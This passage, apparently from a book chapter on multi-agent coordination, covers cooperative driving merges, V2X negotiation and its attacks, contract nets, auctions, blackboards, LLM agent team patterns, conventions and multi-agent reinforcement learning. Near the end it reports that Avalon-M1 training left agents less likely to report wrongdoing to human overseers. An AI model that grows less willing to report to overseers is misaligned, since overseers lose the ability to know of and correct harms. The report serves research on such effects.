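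*Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes a complete merge that the US Federal Highway Administration tested on a closed track in Florida. Two cars formed a platoon (a group that drives close together under a leader), and a third car on the merging lane sent the leader a request to join. The leader accepted, and the third car followed an agreed path onto the main lane. The cars drove at 30–35 miles per hour, a little over half the speed in the example above, and joined only at the front or rear of the platoon. Later tests still had to cover driving on public roads and opening a gap in the middle of the platoon, which is closer to what a merging car needs in dense traffic.

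The agency also mentions up to 28% more traffic overall, up to 80% more at a bottleneck, and journeys up to 35% shorter. All three figures come from simulations, and the track tests did not measure them.

Cooperative manoeuvres have been slow to reach customers. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) reported that manufacturers were adding radio warnings to new models but that negotiated manoeuvres were further off. The European standard for them was still a draft in January 2025. One obstacle is that a car can negotiate only with another equipped car. If one car in ten were equipped, and these cars were spread evenly through the traffic, about one merge in a hundred would involve two of them, so the first buyers would pay for a feature they could rarely use.

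Sharing intentions may be easier to introduce because human-driven cars can do it too. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) sent messages about a human-driven car's intentions from that car on two motorways in Michigan. They had estimated the car's likely range of speeds from records of how a person drove.

### What richer messages cost

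A longer exchange uses up time that the cars need for the manoeuvre. If the motorway car responds at once, it can brake at a gentle 2 m/s² for 2.1 seconds and then hold 20.7 m/s. If it starts two seconds later, it has to brake for 3.8 seconds and drops to 17.3 m/s. If it waits more than about 2.3 seconds, braking at that rate can no longer open the gap in time. Häfner and colleagues propose a limit of one second for negotiations, because the traffic may change too much if they take longer.

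The cars in the 2026 simulations could not manage this merge. They could predict traffic only five seconds ahead and any merge they planned had to finish within that time, so the merging car could not send its request until one second had passed. If the negotiation then took the full second allowed, the motorway car would start to slow down at two seconds. It would brake at 2 m/s² for only one second and then hold its speed. By 7.5 seconds it would have fallen back about 10 metres, but the gap requires 27.5 metres.

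More participants make agreement harder to reach. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) examined a draft of J3186 in which a single refusal ended the negotiation. Under that rule, if each car independently accepts nine requests out of ten, a request to five cars will succeed only 59% of the time.

Detailed messages are also larger, and the radio loses more of them. Wang and colleagues described the same intention in two ways. A range of speeds and accelerations took 51 bytes, while a list of the stretches of road the car would occupy took up to 1,231 bytes. The larger messages were lost more often as the distance grew, and losses were worse in the city than in the country. But in a simulated merge, sharing intentions was almost as useful when only 40% of messages arrived as when all did, since each message covered the next ten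 seconds. Losing a request or acceptance does more harm, so cars repeat these messages every tenth of a second.

#### False messages

A car that acts on what others tell it can be deceived, as the lying cars in the parking simulations showed. Monteuuis and colleagues found 16 possible attacks on the draft of J3186 and rated eight high risk. In one, an attacker negotiates separately with two cars and sends both to the same place at the same time. In another, the attacker invents several cars that make and accept requests. An attacker can also refuse every request, which is hard to distinguish from a run of honest refusals.

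Digital signatures prove that a message comes from a registered sender and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. A car can check another car's reported position with its camera, but Häfner and colleagues point out that it can check a statement about what that car will do in four seconds only by projecting from what it senses now. A false statement about future behavior also has more serious consequences than a false warning does today, since today's warnings leave the decision to a human driver.

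Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that cars compare each promise with the sender's later behaviour, look for overlaps between the parts of a proposed manoeuvre, and report offenders. These checks would eventually catch many attackers, but by then the first victim may have braked or changed lanes.

#### Autonomy and liability

A car in class A or B gives up nothing by receiving messages. In class C it can still refuse, but if it accepts, it has less freedom to change speed for the next few seconds. In SAE International's version of class D, it cannot refuse.

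Lawyers then have to decide who is liable for a crash. Häfner and colleagues report that in Germany, if a car park's own system causes an accident while steering a driverless car to its space, the system's operator is liable, not the car's manufacturer. They found no equivalent answer for two cars of different makes that collide because one acted on a message from the other.

#### Agreeing on what a message calls for

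A standard can specify the format of a request without specifying how cars respond to it, so two cars may read the same message correctly and still respond incompatibly. ETSI gives the example of an entering car that accepts a margin of less than a second, while the car on the motorway requires a larger one. The entering car detects no conflict and does nothing, while the other detects a conflict that is not being resolved. ETSI says each car must then fall back on a safe action, usually slowing down, regardless of which has priority. In the merge, this could again lead both cars to brake.

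The optional costs have the same problem. Each manufacturer would calculate them with its own formula, so 0.3 from one car might mean a greater sacrifice than 0.5 from another. ETSI regards them only as a guide to the trend. A common formula would make the numbers comparable, but manufacturers would first have to agree on how to weigh a passenger's comfort against a stranger's delay.

Regional differences add to the difficulty, since cars negotiate explicitly for road space under the American procedure, while the European one will probably rely on changes in shared trajectories. Häfner and colleagues suggest that all cars should at least be able to interpret each other's planned movements for the next three to five seconds, even if they can't negotiate. That would be a useful minimum, but the two cars in the example are six seconds from the merge point and could use more warning.

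### Starting from what partners need

Rich messages take more resources, so it makes sense to find out which ones a task requires. The SAE classes don't help much with this because they sort messages by content. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts with the work. In its method, developed for teams of people and robots, designers check whether partners can observe, predict and direct one another.

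The designer divides a job into small tasks, then rates how well each partner could do each task alone and whether another partner could help. Wherever one partner depends on another or could benefit from its help, the designer asks what each would have to observe, predict or direct for this to work. For the merge, the answers might look like this:

| | The merging car needs | The motorway car needs |
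|---|---|---|
| **To observe** | whether a gap is opening | where the merging car is and how fast it is going |
| **To predict** | whether the gap will last until it arrives | whether it will go ahead or give up |
| **To direct** | a way to ask for the gap | a way to refuse, or to call the merge off |

The questions roughly match the SAE classes, with status for observing, intentions for predicting, and agreement or orders for directing. But partners can meet some of these needs without messages. The merging car can detect by radar whether a gap is opening, and it may be able to predict what the other driver will do from a traffic rule. The method may also reveal that a protocol in a high class lacks a message it needs. Two cars could have good messages for requesting and accepting a plan, and still be unable to predict each other if neither announces that it has dropped the plan.

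Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which people guided a simulated rescue robot over a poor communication link. Their team came first out of 26. We can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill, but the task rewarded sending only what the partners needed. However, the table for the merge doesn't include deadlines. It shows that the merging car needs a way to ask for a gap, but engineers still have to work out that the answer must come within about two seconds.

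## Who decides which agent does what?

In the merge, two cars had one conflict to settle. A hospital with ten robots and forty deliveries a morning has to decide all day which robot does what, with exactly one robot taking each delivery. Engineers can have a single coordinator assign the tasks, let the robots bid for them, have the robots exchange plans and adjust to each other, or have them post what they find in a common store.

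The right design depends partly on what the agents need from each other. Durfee (1999), in a chapter of the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, distinguishes task sharing from result sharing. In task sharing, an agent with too much work divides it up, passes pieces to other agents and combines their answers. In result sharing, agents tell each other what they have worked out, so they can check each other's answers, combine partial answers, or use one answer to improve another.

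A network of sensors that tracks vehicles over a large area needs to share both tasks and results. The agents can first share tasks to settle which sensor watches which area. But once vehicles move between areas, one agent's work depends on what its neighbours have seen, and nobody can foresee which neighbours those will be. The agents then have to exchange results, including tentative ones that may be wrong. Sending too many results risks what Durfee calls distraction. Agents that all receive the same promising result may all start working on the same part of the problem, much as the informed cars all drove to the same parking space.

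### A central coordinator

One way to divide a job is to have a single agent plan all of it. In Durfee's account, the coordinator works as follows:

1. It draws up a plan for the whole job, with as few restrictions as possible on the order of the steps.
2. It divides the plan into parts, and tries to keep steps that depend on each other in the same part.
3. Where a step in one part has to wait for a step in another, it adds a message between the two agents.
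4. It assigns the parts. If no suitable agent is free, it goes back and divides the job differently.
5. It starts the agents and, if necessary, monitors their progress.

Suppose two robots have to prepare a room for a new patient. One takes the used linen to the laundry while the other fetches clean linen. They can work at the same time, except that the second robot can't make up the bed until the first has cleared it. The coordinator therefore has the first robot send a message when the bed is clear. Splitting the job much further would be pointless, because eventually handing over a task takes longer than doing it.

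Loke describes several central coordinators for road junctions without traffic lights. In one scheme, a unit at the junction receives each vehicle's position, speed and destination, and sends back guidance that almost eliminates stopping. Another scheme assumes perfect radio contact within 150 metres, which real junctions can't guarantee. In a weaker form of central control, the coordinator only manages the information and each vehicle decides its own movements.

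A central coordinator suits jobs where it can learn everything relevant in time and the agents will follow its instructions. It needs few messages. For ten robots and ten tasks, it can broadcast the task list once, receive ten replies with each robot's costs, send ten instructions and receive ten reports, for a total of 31 messages. However, a robot that finds a lift out of order has to report this and wait for new instructions. If the coordinator breaks down, the robots receive no more work unless a backup has an up-to-date copy of the plan.

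### The contract net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, showed how agents could distribute tasks without a central coordinator. Any agent with a task to pass on becomes the manager of that task, and any agent that might do it is a potential contractor. They then go through four steps:

1. **Announce.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
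2. **Bid.** Each agent that meets the requirements ranks the announcements it has received. When it is free, it bids on the task that suits it best.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and gives the contract to the best bidder. It need not wait for the deadline if it already has a good enough bid.
4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and sends the manager the results.

A contractor can also divide its task and become the manager of the pieces. Meanwhile, the original manager can take on work for others.

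Managers and contractors choose each other, and their preferences may differ. In Smith's simulated sensor network, the managers could process data but had no sensors. Each manager looked for contractors spread across its area with a variety of sensors, while each sensor agent tried to work for the nearest manager, to reduce the risk of communication problems. A sensor agent therefore waited to bid until just before the deadline set by the nearest manager it knew of, in case a nearer one made an announcement.

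The contract net suits groups whose members differ in ability or workload, where no agent has an up-to-date picture of all the others, but it needs more messages. If ten robots can take one task each, managers announce ten tasks one after another, and every free robot bids, the group sends 10 announcements, 55 bids, 10 awards and 10 reports. That makes 85 messages, compared with the coordinator's 31. Each award also has to wait for bids. Smith's requirements for bidders reduce the traffic, as does sending an announcement only to agents likely to be suitable.

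Losing a contractor does limited damage, because the manager can announce the task again. A more common failure is that nobody bids. In another chapter of the same textbook, Huhns and Stephens suggest that the manager ask for immediate replies such as "eligible but busy", so that it can tell whether to wait or change the task. Durfee adds that the manager can relax its requirements, divide the work differently or try again later. Waiting too long to retry leaves robots idle, while retrying too often floods the network. When there are more tasks than free robots, it can be better for robots to announce when they are free and for managers to offer them work.

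Huhns and Stephens also point out that a manager is not obliged to tell the losing bidders that it has made an award. A joint commitment would include this duty, but a contract net includes it only if the designer adds it.

### Awarding one task at a time

Even when every robot bids honestly and every manager picks the best bid, the result can be poor. Suppose robots R1 and R2 can each take one of two deliveries, T1 and T2. The table gives the minutes each robot would need for each delivery.

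| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 2 | 3 |
| **R2** | 3 | 7 |

The manager announces T1 first. R1 bids 2 and R2 bids 3, so R1 gets the contract. When the manager announces T2, only R2 is free, and it needs 7 minutes. The total is 2 + 7 = 9 minutes. If the manager had planned both deliveries together, it would have given T2 to R1 and T1 to R2, for a total of 3 + 3 = 6 minutes. Since the robots work at the same time, they would also have finished both deliveries in 3 minutes instead of 7.

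R1's bid for T1 was accurate, but it didn't include what the hospital would lose if R1 were unavailable for T2. R1 is one minute faster than R2 on T1 and four minutes faster on T2, so it is more useful on T2. The manager would have found the better arrangement by chance if it had announced T2 first.

A more reliable remedy is to collect bids for both tasks before awarding either. Ten robots and ten tasks allow more than 3.6 million possible assignments, but standard algorithms can find the best one without checking them all. The harder problem is that one manager must know about all the tasks and hold the early ones until the others arrive, which brings back some of the delay of a central coordinator and some of the dependence on it.

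The robots could instead swap tasks after the award, if neither has started. R1 would then lose one minute and R2 would save four. Robots with the same owner should make the swap. If they had different owners, R1's owner would want compensation for at least the lost minute, and R2's owner could pay up to the value of the four minutes saved without ending up worse off.

### Auctions for road space and other scarce resources

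Agents can also bid for something they all want to use. Loke describes a scheme in which vehicles that need the same stretch of road hold an auction for it. Each bid depends on how useful that stretch of road would be to the vehicle, given its goal, its position and the areas it can reach. The same procedure works at a junction, a roundabout or beside an obstacle.

In the earlier merge, going second would have delayed the merging car by 1.9 seconds and the motorway car by 1.1. If both bid these amounts, the merging car wins and the motorway car gives way, which loses the least time.

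If bids cost nothing, though, each car can simply bid more than the space is worth to it. A well-known remedy is to make the winner pay the second-highest bid. The merging car would then pay the equivalent of 1.1 seconds to save 1.9 seconds. If the motorway car had exaggerated and bid 2.5, it would have won but paid the equivalent of 1.9 seconds to save only 1.1. Such payments require a system that both owners trust, and they favour passengers who can afford to pay more to save time.

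An auction suits conflicts over a clearly defined resource whose value differs from agent to agent. It takes at least one exchange of bids, which may be too slow for cars that are already close. The result also has to be announced, because if a bid is lost in transmission, each car may identify itself as the winner.

Durfee describes a way to allocate resources that agents can book in advance, without using prices. Suppose several robots need the hospital's lift. Each robot tells the lift's controller when it wants the lift, and the controller adds up the demand for each period and sends back the totals. The robots then try to reserve the most contested periods first, and plan their other work around the results. Settling the hardest conflicts early saves them from making easy arrangements that they would later have to undo.

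### Partial global planning

Bidding settles who takes a task, but agents may discover only while working that their tasks are related. Partial global planning, which Durfee and Lesser, in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, developed for such cases, has agents exchange plans and keep revising them. Suppose agents West and East are analysing data from neighbouring sensors, and a lorry has driven from one area into the other:

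1. West and East each make a plan for analysing their own data.
2. Each reduces its plan to the main steps and sends this summary to the agents that need it.
3. An agent that receives a summary looks for goals that belong together. Here, both agents may be tracking parts of the same journey.
4. It combines the related plans into a partial global plan, and changes the order of steps where this would avoid duplicate work or help another agent. West might analyse the data from near the border first, so that East knows where to start looking.
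5. It plans which results the agents should send each other, and which agent should put them together.
6. Each agent adjusts its own plan and gets on with the work. When circumstances change, the agents exchange plans again.

The plan is partial because no agent needs to know the whole job. Durfee and Lesser accept that the agents' plans may be incomplete, out of date or inconsistent with each other. Their method is meant to produce satisfactory cooperation even when conditions change too fast for the agents to agree completely.

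The main difficulty is deciding which changes to report. Suppose robot A has agreed to hand a parcel to robot B at ten o'clock. If A reports every delay of a few seconds, B may revise its plan each time and then have to notify robot C, which may revise its own plan in a way that affects A. Durfee warns that such a chain reaction can take more effort than the better timing saves. If A reports only delays of more than ten minutes, B may follow an outdated plan and waste nine minutes waiting. The designer has to set a threshold for reporting, and no threshold avoids both problems entirely.

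Exchanging plans can also take many messages. If each of ten agents sends its plan separately to all the others, one round takes 90 messages, so the method specifies which agents need to know what. The method suits work in which tasks overlap unpredictably and agents can recover from some poor coordination. Durfee considers it unsuitable for air traffic control, where aircraft need guarantees before they act, because the agents' plans may never stop changing.

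### The blackboard

Agents can share results by writing them in a common store, called a blackboard, instead of sending them to one another. Huhns and Stephens compare the method to a group of specialists sitting beside a real blackboard. Someone writes the problem on the board, and each specialist watches for a chance to contribute. One specialist's contribution may give another the information they need to add their own, and the group continues this way until they have solved the problem.

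In a blackboard system, each specialist program registers the kinds of change on the blackboard that it responds to. When such a change appears, the program estimates how useful its contribution would be and what resources it would need, before doing the work. A separate control component compares these estimates and chooses which program to run next. That program writes its contribution on the blackboard, which may trigger new estimates from other programs. Entries can be tentative and contradict each other.

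In a traditional blackboard system, agents share results, but a central component decides which agent works next. This design suits problems where nobody can tell in advance which expertise will be needed or in what order. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes it for language-model agents for this reason.

An agent writes each result to the shared store once, however many others use it, but the others don't benefit until they next read the store or receive notice of the change. All the agents must interpret the entries the same way. The whole group suffers if the store fails, and an agent may act on an entry that is no longer true.

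### Present systems of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents use versions of most of these designs. *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026, describes five patterns. In one, an agent produces an answer and another checks it, sending it back until it passes or they reach a limit on attempts. The other four are ways of distributing work, and each resembles an older design.

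| Pattern | How an agent gets its work | Closest older design |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator and subagents** | A lead agent gives it one limited task, and it stops after reporting | Central coordinator |
| **Agent team** | It stays active and claims one task after another from a shared queue | Contract net, without competing bids |
| **Message bus** | A router sends it events on topics to which it has subscribed | The notices in a blackboard system, without the common store |
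| **Shared state** | It reads a common store and decides for itself what to do next | Blackboard, without a control component |

Central designs are the most common. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing such systems, counts them among the most widely used in practice. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that the most frequent designs on one platform were the orchestrator and the router, a central agent that passes requests to specialists. Bidding may be less useful here than among robots. If the workers are copies of one model, they have little reason to bid differently, and a lead agent can often start a new copy instead of looking for a free one.

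Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator, because it handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead, and changing the design if it struggles. An orchestrator suits clearly separate tasks, such as checking software for security, style and test coverage. Its weakness is that everything passes through the lead agent. If the security agent finds a flaw that affects the software's overall structure, the lead agent has to recognise this and tell the agent checking the structure. Important details often disappear after several such handovers.

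The other patterns reduce this burden but have their own weaknesses. A team suits long, independent tasks, such as converting different parts of a large program, but two workers may make incompatible changes to the same file. A message bus suits work that arrives unpredictably, such as security alerts, but if its router drops or misdirects an event, nothing crashes, so the error may go unnoticed.

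Shared state suits research in which one agent's findings help another, and it lets the work continue if any one agent stops. Its worst failure is a loop in which agents keep responding to each other's findings, using computing power without getting closer to an answer. Locks can stop two agents from writing to the store at once, but they can't stop this loop. Anthropic advises designers to set a time limit, end the work after several rounds without new findings, or appoint an agent to decide when the answer is good enough. The last option brings back part of the blackboard's old control component.

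### An unplanned blackboard

A blackboard can also arise by accident. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes an exercise at the software consultancy Thoughtworks in which ten engineers took four days to build a system for handling airline disruptions, using coding agents. The agents kept their code and plans in one shared repository. To catch errors early, the engineers told them to continually save their changes there and fetch everyone else's. As a side effect, every agent could see the others' plans and progress.

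One agent was building a component that searched for ways to deal with a disruption. The search depended on a component that another agent was building, which judged whether a solution would work. When one agent marked a line of its plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. When the work was finished, the waiting agent could see this and read notes on how to connect the two components. The engineers then began to use this arrangement deliberately, telling one agent to watch the repository for another's work and integrate it when it arrived.

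The agents shared intentions as well as results, so the arrangement also somewhat resembled partial global planning. But it depended on frequent updates, which overloaded the system that tested each change. The engineers switched to saving larger pieces of finished work, so the agents no longer got regular updates on each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander recommends keeping a channel for these updates separate from the code, and doubts that prompting could reliably reproduce the same behaviour. The exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much time the shared plans saved.

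### Testing central and peer-to-peer teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, all given the same tools and instructions and a matched limit on total steps. The tests used nine language models from three companies and six kinds of task. In central teams, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work. In peer-to-peer teams, all the agents exchanged views over several rounds to reach a consensus. Hybrid teams combined these two designs. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and their answers were simply joined together.

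The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Central team | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| **Finding information on the web** | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| **Office work** | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| **Fixing software** | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| **Planning in the game Minecraft** | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Central and peer-to-peer teams never differed by more than five points, and neither was consistently better. On two of the tasks, the difference between a team and a single agent was much larger, but the team did better on one and worse on the other. On the sixth task, operating a computer by typed commands, a central team scored 27.8 and a single agent scored 34.4.

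The run records suggest why. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately, then combine their findings. Even independent teams, whose agents did not coordinate, scored 57% higher than a single agent, so most of the gain came from working in parallel. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A central team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both facts were available at once, and used up its budget on messages about them.

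Kim and colleagues estimate that, for the same performance, central teams used about 3.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent, peer-to-peer teams about 3.6 times as many, and hybrid teams 6.2 times as many. The study does not show that peer-to-peer teams use far fewer tokens by doing without an orchestrator.

Central checking seemed to keep mistakes from spreading. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures, taking a single agent as 1. The figure was 4.4 for central teams, 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams and 17.2 for independent teams. The teams differed much less from a single agent in how many tasks they failed, with error rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high. The measure of extra work also did not help predict performance once the analysis allowed for other factors, so it is weak evidence for choosing a central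 design.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model that picked the best design for 87% of the configurations they had held back to test it, but it was much less accurate at predicting actual scores. They found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The study's strongest models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available. If this pattern still holds, a single current model will pass that mark on more kinds of task, and dividing the work will be worthwhile on fewer.

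## Can agents cooperate without messages or agreements?

Agents can use up much of their budget on messages, as the central teams did in Minecraft, but some groups cooperate without them. The puck-gathering robots built their heap without sending a message, and drivers keep to one side of the road without consulting each other. An agent can infer its partner's plan by watching it, react to traces that others have left, or follow a convention.

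Agents that can send messages may still fail to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that could talk to each other while each built something impressive. More than half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Other agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players do best together by cooperating but each gains in any one round by defecting. They could also communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

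### Watching a partner

Plan inference means working out what an agent intends from what it does. In Jennings's example of the two exits, one robot inferred the wrong plan from a single movement. A more careful robot would consider several explanations and adjust their probabilities as it saw more.

Suppose robot A thinks that robot B is equally likely to leave by exit 1 or exit 2, and then sees B head towards exit 2. A robot leaving by exit 2 goes that way 90% of the time. A robot leaving by exit 1 does so 30% of the time, when it has something to fetch there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B will leave by exit 2 is now

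(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

B then stops at a shelf near exit 2. Among robots that go that way, 80% of those leaving by exit 1 stop at the shelf, compared with 10% of those leaving by exit 2. The same calculation lowers the probability of exit 2 to about 0.27, so A should now expect B at exit 1.

A eventually identified the plan, but only after the second observation, and it needed to know how robots with each plan usually behave. With the message "I am leaving by exit 1", A would have known the plan immediately.

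An agent can also act in a way that reveals something to a partner who is watching. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game in which Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice can see which it is, and they can't talk. Alice decides whether to jump, and then Bob decides whether to pull the lever. Jumping makes sense only if there is a trampoline, so if Alice jumps, Bob can safely pull.

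Two widely used learning algorithms usually settle on strategies in which Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, because neither player gains by changing alone. Several language models found the better strategy by reasoning about both players' choices together.

### Leaving traces

Stigmergy is coordination through changes that agents make to their surroundings. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe termites, whose building prompts other termites to build more. The puck-gathering robots worked this way too, since each heap affected where robots left their next pucks. Rocha (2002) notes in *Fostering Cooperation among Intelligent Machines* that roboticists often call this kind of collective behaviour swarm cooperation and contrast it with explicit cooperation.

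Ants find short routes by laying scent and following it. In the early 1990s, Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned this into a method for computers. A simplified version could help delivery robots choose between two corridors by means of marks on a shared map:

1. Both corridors start with a mark of 1.
2. Each robot picks a corridor at random, with a probability proportional to the corridor's mark.
3. At the end of the round, the map halves both marks, so that old information fades.
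4. Each robot then adds 1 divided by the number of minutes its crossing took to the mark of the corridor it used.
5. The robots start again from step 2.

Suppose there are ten robots and two corridors, one that takes one minute and another that takes two. In the first round, about five robots use each. The short corridor's mark becomes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 and the long one's becomes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, so each robot has a 65% chance of taking the short corridor in the next round. On average, this chance rises to 74% and then 80% in the two rounds after that, although no robot compares the two corridors.

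If someone locks the short corridor, no robot can add to its mark, and after four rounds only a sixteenth of it is left. Bad luck can mislead the group for a while. If nine of the first ten robots happen to take the long corridor, the probability of choosing the short one drops to 23% and takes about three more rounds to get back above half.

Whether this counts as cooperating without messages is debatable. The marks on the map are messages with no particular addressee, and an engineer had to decide what they mean. A heap of pucks is different, because no robot put it there to inform the others. The shared data store in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment falls in between, because agents saved numbers for their own use that others turned out to need.

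### Following a convention

Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Giving way works well with human drivers, who take the opening, but two cars that follow the same cautious rule can both wait indefinitely. A convention for a narrow passage has to give the two sides different instructions based on something both can see, such as "the eastbound car goes first".

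If nothing distinguishes the agents, they can choose at random. Suppose each hospital robot tosses a coin to decide whether to enter the passage or wait. Half the time they will choose differently, so one enters while the other waits. Otherwise they toss again. On average, each robot tosses twice. Pauses of random length would also have freed the robots that kept backing out and coming back in together.

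Identical agents can clash even when each makes a sensible choice. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a computer game together, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, all running on the same model. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents that share a model and have similar instructions tend to make similar choices even when they have a huge number of options, and nothing here ensured that their names would differ. If each agent had added a random four-digit number to the name, the chance of any clash among the 30 would have been about 4%.

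Similarity can be useful when agents need to make the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and García gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree, but most models tended to pick the more popular option. The probability of choosing an option was

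P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the option's share of the group minus the other option's share, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. If 60 agents out of 100 favour an option, m is 0.2. With a β of 2, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 69%, so the majority tends to grow. With a β of 0.5 the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. A lasting majority requires a β above 1.

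For most models, β fell as groups grew. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that the largest group able to agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its re-analysis, models recognised a three-to-one majority in groups of any size, but became worse at recognising a narrow majority as the group grew.

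These agents were following the crowd without a goal, and De Marzo told Öz that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks. The crowd may also be wrong, or a few agents may be steering it. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, cites experiments in which language-model agents had to settle on a name for an object and a minority could sway the outcome.

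### Learning to cooperate

Agents can learn conventions through reinforcement learning, so engineers don't have to write them. Each agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. To train a team, designers usually give every agent the same reward.

In the late 2010s, researchers often combined central training with separate execution. During training, a program that has access to every agent's observations and actions evaluates how well the team is doing and adjusts the agents' behaviour. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it can observe itself. This is an approximate way to find good joint policies for a Dec-POMDP too large to solve exactly.

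When agents share a reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. Suppose robot A finds the missing infusion pump while robot B stands still, and the team receives a reward of 1. If both robots get full credit, B learns that standing still earns a reward. Designers can instead compare the team's reward with an estimate of what it would have received if one robot had acted differently. The team would have received nothing if A had also stood still, so A gets a credit of 1. B gets none, because the team would still have received 1 if B had searched. These estimates become harder to make as teams grow and tasks get longer.

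Most teams of language-model agents have so far relied on written instructions. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that developers would stop assigning fixed roles and would train models to coordinate. Several groups had done so by late 2026, but they differed in how they handled the problem of crediting each agent for its part in the team's result. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) avoids the problem by training only the lead agent and keeping its subagents fixed. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls it the bottleneck for teams of language models and gives each agent its own written feedback. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains both the lead agent and the subagents, and bases the subagents' credit on what their reports contributed.

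Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, made no attempt to work out who contributed what. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model with no roles or leader. For each problem, eight separate teams made an attempt, and every member of a team received the same credit:

credit = (team's reward − average reward of the eight teams) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards.

If two teams succeed and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0, each member of a successful team gets about +1.7 and everyone else gets about −0.6. An idle member of a successful team gets undeserved credit. But if idleness is just as common in teams that fail, the credit and the blame cancel out over many problems.

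In one task, each of four agents held a private number, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all four numbers. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, teams succeeded 13% of the time, although the agents could still send messages. Sending its number helped an agent's partners but not the agent itself, so many agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own. In about 80% of the teams trained on a shared reward, each agent ended up broadcasting its number exactly once.

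This task can't be done without messages, and it gets harder as the team grows. Suppose an agent receives and correctly records each partner's number 95% of the time. It will have all three partners' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but all 15 only 46% of the time in a team of 16. With 12 agents, the trained teams still did better than the alternatives, but every method struggled with 16.

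In the other task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Every agent saw the doors listed in the same order, so agents with the same habits went down the same branch, much as the 18 coding agents had chosen the same name. Teams trained without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door than when it was behind the first. Teams with messages did about equally well wherever the exit was, because their members claimed different branches. Their overall success rate was 19 points higher. Individual rewards worked about as well as a shared reward, since reporting an empty branch disadvantaged the sender little and helped everyone. Jha and colleagues used only two tasks and trained each version once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

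*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) also gave every agent the same credit, but used a much larger model. A lead agent could bring in up to eight specialists, all running on that model. During training, the average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The full team of nine beat a single agent on 12 of the tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. A single agent that could use as many tokens as the team achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain, so the team's main benefit was that it reached similar scores about three times faster.

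The agents still refused almost all harmful actions, but as a side effect of the training, they became less likely to report wrongdoing to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test that explanation.

Without this kind of training, models often fail to pool what they know. *TeamGym* (2026) tested eight language models on decisions in law, finance, medicine and software. Success rates were an average of 22.9 percentage points lower when the key facts were spread among several agents than when one model had them all. Training on the quality of the team's final decision reduced this weakness.

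### Partners who have never met

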